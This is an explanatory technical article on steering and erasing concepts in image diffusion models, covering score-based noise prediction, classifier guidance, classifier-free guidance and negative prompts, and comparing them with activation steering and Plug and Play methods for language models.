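# Steering and erasing concepts in image diffusion models, compared with steering language models

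## Diffusion models, language models and steering vectors

An image diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt. It learns from a very large collection of captioned images and picks up styles and subjects that its makers, or other people, might prefer it not to reproduce. From 2021 on, researchers developed ways to push these models toward or away from a concept, meaning here any style, object, attribute or kind of content that a prompt can name or a set of images can show. Some methods act only while the model is generating. Others, known as concept erasure, change the trained model to try to stop it from producing the concept.

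From 2022 on, mostly in other papers, researchers learned to steer language models, which write text by predicting one word or word piece after another. They added a vector, a list of numbers, to the network's internal state as it ran. This seems similar to steering diffusion models, since both methods find a direction that stands for a concept and push along it. Whether they are in fact similar depends on how the two kinds of network work.

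### Predicting noise, and the score

Later image models built on the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. To train the network, take an image x₀, pick a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so x₁ is almost clean and x₁₀₀₀ is practically pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts ε, the noise that was added. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and ε over many images, steps and draws of noise.

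Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise and repeats one update a thousand times:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε(xₜ)) + σₜz

Here ε(xₜ) is the network's noise prediction, αₜ is the ratio of ᾱₜ to ᾱₜ₋₁, and z is fresh noise. Each step subtracts a small portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little new noise. The steps have to be small because early predictions are vague. When the input is nearly pure noise, the best guess is an average over many possible pictures. Ho and colleagues found that plain squared error worked much better than the loss derived from probability theory. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, using squared error lowered the FID (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17.

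The noise prediction can also be understood in terms of the score, and most steering methods for images depend on this interpretation. The score of an image x is the gradient of its log probability, ∇ₓ log p(x). It gives the small change in pixels that would raise the image's probability fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, describes it as a field of arrows pointing toward regions of higher probability. A probability density has to integrate to one over all possible images, and nobody can compute the constant that makes it do so. The score avoids this problem because the logarithm turns the constant into a separate term, whose gradient is zero.

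The mixing formula connects the two quantities. If x₀ is known, xₜ follows a Gaussian distribution centred on √ᾱₜ · x₀ with variance 1 − ᾱₜ. The gradient of its log density is −(xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀)/(1 − ᾱₜ), which is just −ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ). The network does not know x₀, but training on squared error drives its output toward the average of ε over all the images that could have led to xₜ, and the same averaging turns the gradient for one image into the score of noisy images in general. So, for a well-trained network,

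∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε(xₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)

The minus sign makes sense because noise points away from plausible pictures. Since logarithms turn products of probabilities into sums, one can steer by adding or subtracting noise predictions and still say which combination of probabilities the result represents. Classifier guidance, the earliest steering method covered here, starts from this property. Language model activations have no such interpretation, which is a reason to be a little wary of the analogy between steering the two kinds of model.

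### How a prompt enters the image

Stable Diffusion, the model on which most of the erasure research ran its experiments, goes back to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They made two changes that matter here. The first saves computation: an autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion process runs on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. (The x in the formulas of later sections is usually such a grid; nothing else about them changes.)

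The second change lets text in. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token, that is, each word or word piece. The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and enlarges it again, and at several depths it contains cross-attention layers. Each of these computes

Q = W_Q · (image features), K = W_K · (text vectors), V = W_V · (text vectors)

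output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each location in the image has a query (a row of Q), and each token has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The layer compares a location's query with all the keys, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. A patch that is turning into sky might put most of its weight on the token "sky". In this design, the prompt affects the image only through the matrices W_K and W_V in each cross-attention layer, so they became the obvious matrices to edit to stop a word from having its usual effect.

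With a prompt or other condition c, the noise prediction is ε(x, c). Without one it is ε(x).

Newer models have changed both the process and the network. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) connect the image x₀ and the noise ε by a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε with t running from 0 to 1. They train the network to predict the velocity along this line, ε − x₀, which is a form of flow matching. In their comparison of 61 training recipes, the plain straight-line version had a worse average rank than one of the older noise-prediction recipes (5.67 against 2.88). The best straight-line version (1.54) trained more often on the middle of the path.

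A steering method that adds and subtracts noise predictions can also be applied to velocity predictions, with a change of scale. Esser and colleagues give the conversion between the two kinds of prediction. On the straight path it reduces to ε = x + (1 − t)v, where ε is the predicted noise and v is the predicted velocity. Two noise predictions at the same x and t therefore differ by (1 − t) times the difference in velocity.

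The change of network causes more problems for the older methods. Esser and colleagues replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture of language models. It cuts the compressed image into patches, puts patches and text tokens into one sequence, and lets attention run over all of them in both directions, with separate weights for text and image. The text side still has key and value matrices, but after the first layer they act on text vectors that already carry information from the image. An edit that assumes information flows only from text to image therefore does not transfer without changes. FLUX, another widely used model, also adopted a transformer, as *ResDiT* (2025) recounts. So did the system in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which reads prompts with a full vision-language model. It generates images in 40 steps, or in 4 with a student model trained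 to imitate the slower one. Most of the erasure methods were developed before these changes.

### Adding a vector to a language model

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes inside its layers while processing an input. In a transformer, most information passes between layers through the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. Because the layers work by adding to the stream, a researcher can add a vector to it too.

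Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, did so with a method called Activation Addition, which needs no training and only a single pair of prompts:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each and record the residual stream just before one chosen layer. Call the recordings h₊ and h₋.
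3. Subtract them. The difference h₊ − h₋ is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, stop before the same layer, add c · (h₊ − h₋) to the stream at the first few token positions, and let the run continue.

The coefficient c sets the strength of the steering. Turner and colleagues usually searched for a coefficient between 3 and 20 and a layer between 6 and 24 at which to add the vector. Given the opening "I hate you because", unsteered GPT-2-XL continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For each demonstration, they picked the most compelling of three pairs of completions.

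In their wedding experiment, they built a vector for the topic of weddings, injected it at one layer of GPT-2-XL at a time, and checked how often the completion contained a wedding-related word. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and became less effective after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained such a word, against about 2% without steering, though this check doesn't measure whether the text made sense. The gains on other topics were smaller. With GPT-3.5 judging relevance, steering with a coefficient of 2 raised the share of completions about the target topic by 5 to 20%, but it had no effect for "art".

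The side effects looked mild. The wedding vector improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings, left those on unrelated sentences about as good as before, and barely changed the answers to a set of factual questions. The results were worse on harder tasks. When Turner and colleagues steered the OPT model away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer LLaMA-3, both changes were small (toxicity went from 0.114 to 0.108). Turner and colleagues also list vectors that failed, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces generally did not give. The method does not change the weights, so the model behaves as it originally did once the vector is no longer added.

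### Older arithmetic on words and faces

Researchers were subtracting one representation from another to isolate a concept long before 2023, and both fields could have drawn on this work. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that a relation such as male to female corresponds to a roughly constant offset between the vectors that a small language model had learned for individual words. For example, "King − Man + Woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "Queen".

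Two years later Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, applied the idea to images and credited the work on word vectors. They trained an autoencoder on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, without using the dataset's labels for 40 attributes. They then encoded all the images and, for a given attribute, subtracted the mean code of the images without it from the mean code of the images with it. Adding the result to the code of a new face gave the face eyeglasses or bangs. Activation Addition is essentially the same method, but with one example on each side instead of thousands. Turner and colleagues cite both this paper and the work on word vectors.

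The best-known of these directions is the "smile vector" from *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016). Adding it produced a smile and subtracting it removed one. Subtracting it also made the face look more male, because women in the photographs smiled much more often than men. White fixed this by repeating images to balance the groups before taking the means. A blur vector had the same problem. People tend to label dark pictures as blurry, so "unblurring" a face also brightened it. Interference, an unwanted change to one concept while editing another, has therefore affected the technique from the start, and it recurs in nearly every erasure method.

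White's vectors could be used both to detect attributes and to change them. The dot product of a face's code with an attribute vector classified the 40 attributes with 86% average accuracy, one percentage point below the best purpose-built network in the comparison. This accuracy is relevant to erasure because it is evidence that the network represents a concept along the direction that detects it.

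None of this transfers directly to a diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses a face into one short code, which is the obvious place to add a vector. A diffusion model generates an image over many steps, and a vector could be added to the noisy image, which is as large as the final one, to the prompt encoding, or to the denoising network's activations at any step. The methods in the following sections differ largely in where and at which steps they intervene.

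### Small changes to the weights

Some of them pick none and alter the weights. Retraining a whole network for each concept is expensive, so many use the shortcut from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, a technique first developed for language models. It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + α · BA

If W₀ has n rows and m columns, B is n by r and A is r by m, where the rank r is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses an example in which n and m are 4,096 and r is 8. The correction then has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. The factor α scales the correction. Setting α to zero restores the original model, and a negative value applies the correction in the opposite direction.

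Although a LoRA is described as fine-tuning, it is similar to a steering vector. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so for an input x the layer outputs W₀x + α(a·x)b. The LoRA adds a multiple of the fixed vector b to the layer's output. That multiple depends on the input, whereas a steering vector is added in the same amount for every input.

The image methods raise at least two questions. The first is whether they do the same thing as steering vectors or only share the terms "direction" and "strength" with them. The second is whether a model that no longer draws a concept has lost it, or still holds it and avoids drawing it only on the prompts that people have tested.

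## Classifier guidance

In early 2021 the best image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator is trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. Users of a GAN can make its images less varied but more convincing. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suspected that diffusion models lagged partly because they had no such control. Simple substitutes, such as adding less random noise at each step, failed because they gave blurry pictures. They succeeded by training a separate image classifier and using its gradient to steer every denoising step.

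### Deriving the method from Bayes' rule

Suppose a diffusion model generates pictures of every kind, and a user wants only those with the label y, say "corgi". Bayes' rule gives the distribution of such pictures:

p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y)

Take logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to the image. The term log p(y) drops out because it doesn't depend on the image, so at every noise level

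∇ log p(xₜ|y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model already supplies. The second comes from a classifier, a network that takes an image and returns a probability for each label. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how to change a network's weights, can also compute how to change the pixels so that the label becomes more probable. Multiplying the whole equation by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) converts it into noise predictions:

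ε̂(xₜ) = ε(xₜ) − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

The sampler then uses ε̂ wherever it would have used ε.

Dhariwal and Nichol use this form for samplers that add no fresh noise. The ordinary sampler draws the next image at each step from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and for this sampler they shift the mean to μ + Σg, where g is the gradient of the classifier's log p(y|x) with respect to x. The shift works because log p(y|x) is nearly linear over such a short step, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean.

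The idea behind classifier guidance predates the use of classifiers. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) showed in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, an early paper on diffusion models, that one can multiply the model's distribution by almost any smooth positive function and that, with small enough steps, this only shifts each step's mean. They used this to clean up noisy images and fill in a missing square in a photograph of bark. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) used a classifier as the function in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* and generated small pictures of cars and horses. Dhariwal and Nichol applied the method to large images and added a multiplier, which proved very important.

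The formula uses p(y|xₜ), the probability of the label given the *noisy* image at step t. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs doesn't estimate that. Early in generation its input would be almost pure noise, unlike anything in its training data, and its gradient would give the sampler very little useful information. Song and colleagues therefore take a labelled image, pick a step, add the noise for that step, and train the classifier to recover the label from the result. Dhariwal and Nichol do the same, using the downsampling half of a U-Net as the classifier. For images 256 pixels wide, this extra training took only the equivalent of 46 days on one graphics processor, compared with 916 for the diffusion model. But needing a classifier trained on noisy images means one generally can't use an existing classifier, as Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*.

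### Multiplying the gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol first tried the formula unchanged on a model trained without labels. The classifier gave the final images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class. Multiplying the gradient by a number w larger than 1 fixed this and raised the classifier's probabilities to nearly 100%.

Since w · log p(y|x) is the logarithm of p(y|x)ʷ, the scaled gradient aims at the distribution

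p(x) · p(y|x)ʷ / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two images that are equally likely under the diffusion model, and to which the classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45. With w = 1 the sampler should produce the first twice as often as the second. With w = 10 it should produce it 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often. A large multiplier thus concentrates generation on images that the classifier finds unmistakable, and unusual or ambiguous members of the class disappear.

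This description is only approximate when w differs from 1. The noisy classifier's p(y|xₜ) is an average of p(y|x₀) over the clean images x₀ that could have produced xₜ, and raising an average to a power generally gives a different result from averaging the powers. Sharpening the classifier separately at each noise level therefore isn't equivalent to adding noise to images from the sharpened distribution. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that such a scale does not in general correspond to a valid probability density. In practice people choose w by trying several values.

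One can also guide a model that already receives the label as an input. Its distribution p(x|y) contains one factor of p(y|x), so guiding it with strength w gives p(x) · p(y|x)ʷ⁺¹. The exponent w + 1 corresponds to the guidance scale s in classifier-free guidance, its successor, which needs no classifier, so s = 1 means no guidance.

### Results on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Besides FID, they measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. They used recall to measure diversity. The table gives their results for models that also receive the label, sampled in 250 steps.

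| Image width | w | FID without guidance | FID with guidance | Recall without | Recall with | FID of BigGAN-deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.5 | 5.91 | 2.97 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 6.02 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 6.95 |
| 512 | 4.0 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 8.43 |

BigGAN-deep was the leading GAN on this data. At 256 and 512 pixels, the diffusion model beat it only with guidance. At 64 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol report no guided result, but the unguided model had an FID of 2.07, against 4.06 for BigGAN-deep. Their lowest FIDs, 3.94 at 256 pixels and 3.85 at 512, came from generating a smaller image with guidance and enlarging it with a second diffusion model.

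Every guided model in the table lost recall, and the loss grew with w. At 256 pixels, raising w from 0 to 1 increased precision from 0.69 to 0.82 and reduced recall from 0.63 to 0.52. At w = 10, precision reached 0.88 and recall fell to 0.32, close to BigGAN-deep's 0.28. The FID, which depends on both, improved from 10.94 to 4.59 at w = 1, then worsened to 9.11 at w = 10. Guidance gave a better combination of precision and recall than BigGAN-deep up to a certain precision, beyond which BigGAN-deep did better.

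In theory, guiding a label-free model with w = 1 produces the same distribution as an unguided model trained with labels. In the same data, however, the FID at 256 pixels was 33.03 for the guided label-free model and 10.94 for the unguided model trained with labels. Guidance at w = 1 even made the label-free model worse than no guidance (26.21), while raising w to 10 lowered its FID to 12.00. The gap may come partly from the label-free model itself, but it also suggests that the classifier's gradient was a poor estimate of the quantity in the formula.

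### The adversarial objection

An attacker can follow an image classifier's gradient to find a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to see but makes the classifier confident in a wrong label. Guided sampling also uses a classifier's gradient to change the pixels at each step, so Ho and Salimans asked whether guidance improves images or merely fools classifiers. A method that misleads classifiers in general could lower FID without making better pictures, because FID is computed from the features of an image classifier, Inception.

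The trial at w = 1, with its 50% probabilities and unrecognisable classes, looks rather like what Ho and Salimans feared, but Dhariwal and Nichol state that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. Ho and Salimans's own method is better evidence, because it reaches a similar trade-off between quality and diversity without using a classifier gradient. The trade-off therefore does not depend on fooling a classifier, though this result does not show how good the classifier's gradients were.

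Ordinary training teaches a classifier to give the right label a high probability, but does not directly constrain how that probability changes with each pixel value. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy. To address this, they used adversarial training. They add noise to a labelled image as before, perturb it further along the classifier's gradient until the classifier gets it wrong, and train the classifier to give the correct label anyway. They stop the attack at the first mistake because a full attack on an already noisy image can overwhelm the classifier early in training. Earlier work had found that the gradients of classifiers trained this way show features that people recognise as belonging to the class.

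With the same kind of diffusion model at 128 pixels, the robust classifier gave an FID of 2.85, against 2.97 for the ordinary one and 5.91 without guidance. Compared with the ordinary classifier, it raised precision from 0.78 to 0.82 and lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.56. These differences are small, and FID is the measure whose reliability is in doubt. The survey by Kawar and colleagues is more persuasive. Raters saw pairs of images made from the same label and the same starting noise, one with each classifier, and clearly preferred the robust version. If the benefit of guidance had come mainly from adversarial noise, a classifier trained to resist such noise should have lost most of that benefit. The ordinary classifier's gradients seem to have been flawed but still useful.

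### Plug and Play Language Models

About a year and a half before Dhariwal and Nichol's paper, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a language model with a classifier's gradient in *Plug and Play Language Models*. They started from the same product, p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x), where x is now a text and a is an attribute such as a topic or a positive tone. They took the idea from an earlier image method, Plug and Play Generative Networks, which combined an image generator with a separate classifier.

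Text raises a difficulty that images don't. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't become slightly different, so there is no useful gradient step on the text itself. Dathathri and colleagues change the model's activations instead. While writing, a transformer stores the keys and values that its attention layers computed for all earlier tokens. Call this store H. What the model writes next depends on the earlier text only through H, so changing H amounts to changing how the model reads what it has written so far. For each new token, the method works as follows:

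1. Run the language model forward and compute log p(a|x) with the attribute model.
2. Backpropagate from that number to the stored keys and values, and move them a small step along the gradient. In the same step, keep the predictions for the next token close to those of the unmodified model.
3. Repeat this update 3 to 10 times.
4. Run the model forward from the altered store, blend the resulting probabilities with the original ones, and draw the next token.

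With ΔH for the accumulated change, α for the step size and γ for a constant that controls how far the gradient's length is normalised, the part of the update that concerns the attribute is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

The attribute model can be tiny. For topics, it was a list of words, and log p(a|x) was the log of the total probability that the next token was one of them. For sentiment, it was a single-layer classifier with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, on top of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The classifier had to score a token that GPT-2 had not yet chosen, so GPT-2 was given the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

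Dathathri and colleagues expected the adversarial problem, so they included the terms that tie the text to the original model. Without these terms, they warn, the method soon produces unrealistic text that still satisfies the classifier. In diffusion guidance, the model's own score has a similar effect, since it also pulls each step toward plausible images.

Human judges rated 11.1% of ordinary GPT-2 passages as on the desired topic, compared with 46.9% of steered ones. Fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Sentiment was harder to steer. Steering raised the share of passages with the right tone from 19.3% to 39.6%, but fluency fell further, from 3.54 to 2.79. Writing several unsteered passages and keeping the one that the classifier scored highest did just as well (41.5%). Combining the two methods raised the share to 73.7%.

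Reversing the gradient pushes text away from an attribute. With a toxicity classifier, this cut the share of toxic continuations after prompts designed to provoke them from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts naming three ethnic groups, toxicity fell for two and rose slightly for the third. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) later found that the Plug and Play model reduced toxicity by only 3.15 points on a standard set of prompts, compared with 23.08 for the paper's own method, even though Plug and Play had access to the classifier that did the final scoring.

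The method was also very slow, because every token needs several forward and backward passes through the language model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, timed it on GPT-2-XL with ten updates per token. The plain model took 0.060 seconds per token and the steered one took 3.116, about 52 times as long. At that rate, a passage of 256 tokens takes over 13 minutes. *Leashing the Inner Demons* reports a slowdown of 7.7 times, perhaps because of different settings. Image guidance adds much less computation relative to its model, since it needs only one gradient per step, through a classifier about a tenth of the diffusion model's size.

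Krause and colleagues did not use gradients. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so they could score every candidate for the next token, which is impossible for images. They multiplied each token's probability by p(a|x) raised to a power greater than 1, the same sharpening that Dhariwal and Nichol applied to images some months later. To compute p(a|x) with little computation, they compared a smaller language model's predictions when conditioned to write with the attribute and when conditioned to write without it. This took 0.095 seconds per token and controlled sentiment slightly better than the Plug and Play method. Turner and colleagues later used steering vectors, which change activations but also need no backpropagation. They applied one precomputed change to every text, whereas Dathathri and colleagues computed a new one for each token.

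### Where the gradients survive

Most image generators now use classifier-free guidance instead, though a textbook by Lu (2026) still covers both methods. Researchers have also used classifier guidance to test whether a concept erased from a model is really gone.

Classifier-based guidance is still used to generate molecules, where the target is often a measurable property and it is natural to train a separate predictor for it. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) uses this guidance as one of its baselines for steering a diffusion model toward drug-like molecules. Requiring generated molecules to be new increased the number of novel ones by 203.4% under classifier-based guidance and by 161.4% under classifier-free guidance.

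In language models, the recent method most similar to Plug and Play is *∇-Reasoner* (2026), which improves a model's reasoning by gradient descent on its token scores during generation. In the simplest version, each token requires a full optimisation, and every step backpropagates through two large models. To reduce this computation, *∇-Reasoner* skips optimisation for tokens that the model already predicts confidently or whose gradient is small, and reuses a computed gradient until the highest-scoring tokens change.

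## Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Ho and Salimans removed the separate classifier from guidance in a 2021 workshop paper, expanded in 2022. Their method, classifier-free guidance, runs the diffusion model twice at each step, once with the label and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Text-to-image models use a prompt in place of the label. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the method as a standard component of the best diffusion and flow-matching models.

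### A classifier made of two predictions

The change to training takes one line of code. For each training image, the program replaces the label c with a blank one with some fixed probability, such as 10%, and otherwise trains as usual. A single network thus learns both ε(x, c) and ε(x). At every sampling step, the sampler then uses

ε̂ = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where s is the guidance scale.

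The bracket acts as a classifier's gradient. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), so a model that knows both distributions already contains a classifier. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x) = −[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]/√(1 − ᾱₜ)

Classifier guidance on a label-free model multiplies this gradient by √(1 − ᾱₜ) and the chosen strength s, then subtracts the result from ε(x). The square roots cancel, which gives the formula above.

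Suppose that, for one of the numbers in the noisy image, the network predicts ε(x) = 0.2 without the prompt and ε(x, c) = 0.5 with it. Setting s = 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At s = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. This is far beyond both predictions, and the network would probably never output it.

Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x), so s = 1 + w. With w = 6.5, the example becomes 3.75 − 1.3, which is again 2.45. Both conventions are in use, so a "guidance strength of 1" can mean no guidance (s = 1, w = 0) or s = 2 (w = 1).

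The derivation assumes exact scores, but a trained network only estimates them. The difference between two estimates may not be the gradient of any function, and then no classifier corresponds to it. Ho and Salimans also cite earlier work in which classifiers built from a generative model through Bayes' rule did worse than classifiers trained directly. They therefore had no guarantee that the method would work and based their case for it on experiments.

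### FID and Inception Score over the scale

They trained models on ImageNet and varied the guidance scale. Besides FID, they measured the Inception Score, which is higher when an image classifier can label each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. The table shows some of their results, with the scale converted to s. They blanked the label 10% of the time when training the smaller model, and they sampled from the larger one in 256 steps.

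| s | FID, 64 pixels | Inception Score, 64 pixels | FID, 128 pixels | Inception Score, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4.0 | 24.83 | 250.4 | 19.77 | 407.4 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance gives the best FID. More guidance makes FID much worse, but the Inception Score keeps rising because it barely penalises a model for drawing the same image of a class every time. At s = 4 the pictures also had visibly saturated colours. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) still lists oversaturated colour and reduced diversity as the usual drawbacks.

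At 128 pixels, classifier-free guidance reached a best FID of 2.43, better than the 2.97 of classifier guidance. But each step needs two passes through the full diffusion model. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compare the methods at similar speed, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance. The method probably became more popular than classifier guidance because it is so simple. It also uses little of the model's capacity, because blanking 10% or 20% of the labels during training worked about equally well, and only 50% was clearly worse.

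Guidance distillation removes the second pass by training a student network to output the guided prediction directly. FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image model, is distilled this way and needs one pass per step.

### What guided sampling produces

Classifier-free guidance, like classifier guidance, sharpens the distribution at each noise level separately, so guided images generally don't follow p(x) · p(c|x)ˢ, the sharpened distribution the formula suggests. Since 2024, several groups have worked out what the sampler produces instead, at least in cases simple enough to solve.

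Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved an example in which an "image" is a single number. The unconditional distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and the condition narrows the variance to 1. The variances after guidance are

- sharpened distribution: 2/(s + 1)
- sampler that adds fresh noise at each step: (2 − 2²⁻²ˢ)/(2s − 1)
- sampler that adds none: 2¹⁻ˢ

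All three equal 1 without guidance (s = 1). At s = 3, the formula gives 0.50, the noisy sampler 0.39 and the noiseless sampler 0.25. At s = 7.5, the values are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.01. Both samplers lose more variety than the formula predicts, and the noiseless one loses nearly all of it at s = 7.5. The effect of a given s therefore depends on the sampler.

Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided step of the noisy sampler is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the prompt followed by a corrective step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics moves a sample along the score and adds a bit of noise, and if repeated long enough, it would settle into a chosen distribution. Here that distribution is the sharpened one at the current noise level, but with scale 2s − 1 instead of s, so 14 for s = 7.5. The sampler takes only one such step before the noise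 level changes, so it keeps moving toward a sharpened distribution without reaching it.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two classes that do not overlap. Guided samples from the first class concentrate at the edge farthest from the second. Sharpening should change nothing here, because every image in the first class has probability 1 of belonging to it, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The samples move to the edge because the two classes overlap while the image is still noisy, so moving away from the second class raises the probability of the right label.

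They proved this for two classes on a line, and the proof also suggests why very strong guidance distorts images. A guided sample first moves beyond the edge of the data, where the network has seen few examples, and later returns. They showed that with any non-zero error in the score, a large enough scale can stop the sample from coming back. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses the more realistic case of many classes in many dimensions and finds the push to the edge only for "surface" classes. With two classes on a line, both are surface classes. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) also finds the mismatch with the sharpened distribution in models that generate tokens instead of pixels, at every guidance strength above zero.

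These analyses assume that the unconditional model accurately represents the whole data distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) dispute this assumption in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, because real unconditional models produce much worse pictures than conditional ones. They model the unconditional distribution as one broad Gaussian, and the images for a given prompt as several clusters at equal distances from its centre. In this setting, they derive the guided distribution exactly. Guidance multiplies each cluster's offset from the centre by s, which exaggerates the cluster's typical features. It also favours images near the one that the sampler would generate if it started from all zeros instead of random noise. This pull has a limit, so strong guidance reduces variety without removing it.

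They tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose images split evenly without guidance, for example between subjects facing left and right. Starting from actual zeros often gave broken images, so they approximated the zero-noise sample by removing the coarse structure from random noise. As the guidance scale rose, more of the images matched that sample, but some still did not. If they are right, guidance works partly because unconditional models are bad, and better unconditional models could make it less useful.

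*Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (Cai, Su and Wang, 2026) reports that the effect of guidance changes during sampling. Early on, guidance shifts the point that samples move toward. In the middle, it enlarges the region they can reach. Near the end, samples behave as they would under the conditional model without guidance.

### Subtracting a concept

Ho and Salimans noticed that their formula lowers an image's unconditional probability by subtracting a score. They believed this was unexplored and suggested it might have other uses. The most important turned out to be subtracting a more specific prediction than the unconditional one.

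Users needed negative prompts because text encoders understand negation badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a nineteenth-century gentleman with a cane and "without a mustache". Stable Diffusion almost always draws the mustache anyway. Putting "a mustache" in a separate negative prompt n and pushing away from it works better.

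In 2022, Liu and colleagues combined several conditions in one image by adding and subtracting noise predictions, in a paper on composable diffusion models. To ask for c but not n, one can use

ε̂ = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)]

This takes three passes per step. The standard negative prompt in image software takes only two, because it puts n where the blank prompt used to be:

ε̂ = ε(x, n) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)]

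With an empty negative prompt, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The two rules look nearly interchangeable, but they behave very differently under attack.

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2022, was the first of these methods designed for safety. It subtracts a fixed description u of unsafe content, whatever the user asks for:

ε̂ = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x) − m · (ε(x, u) − ε(x))]

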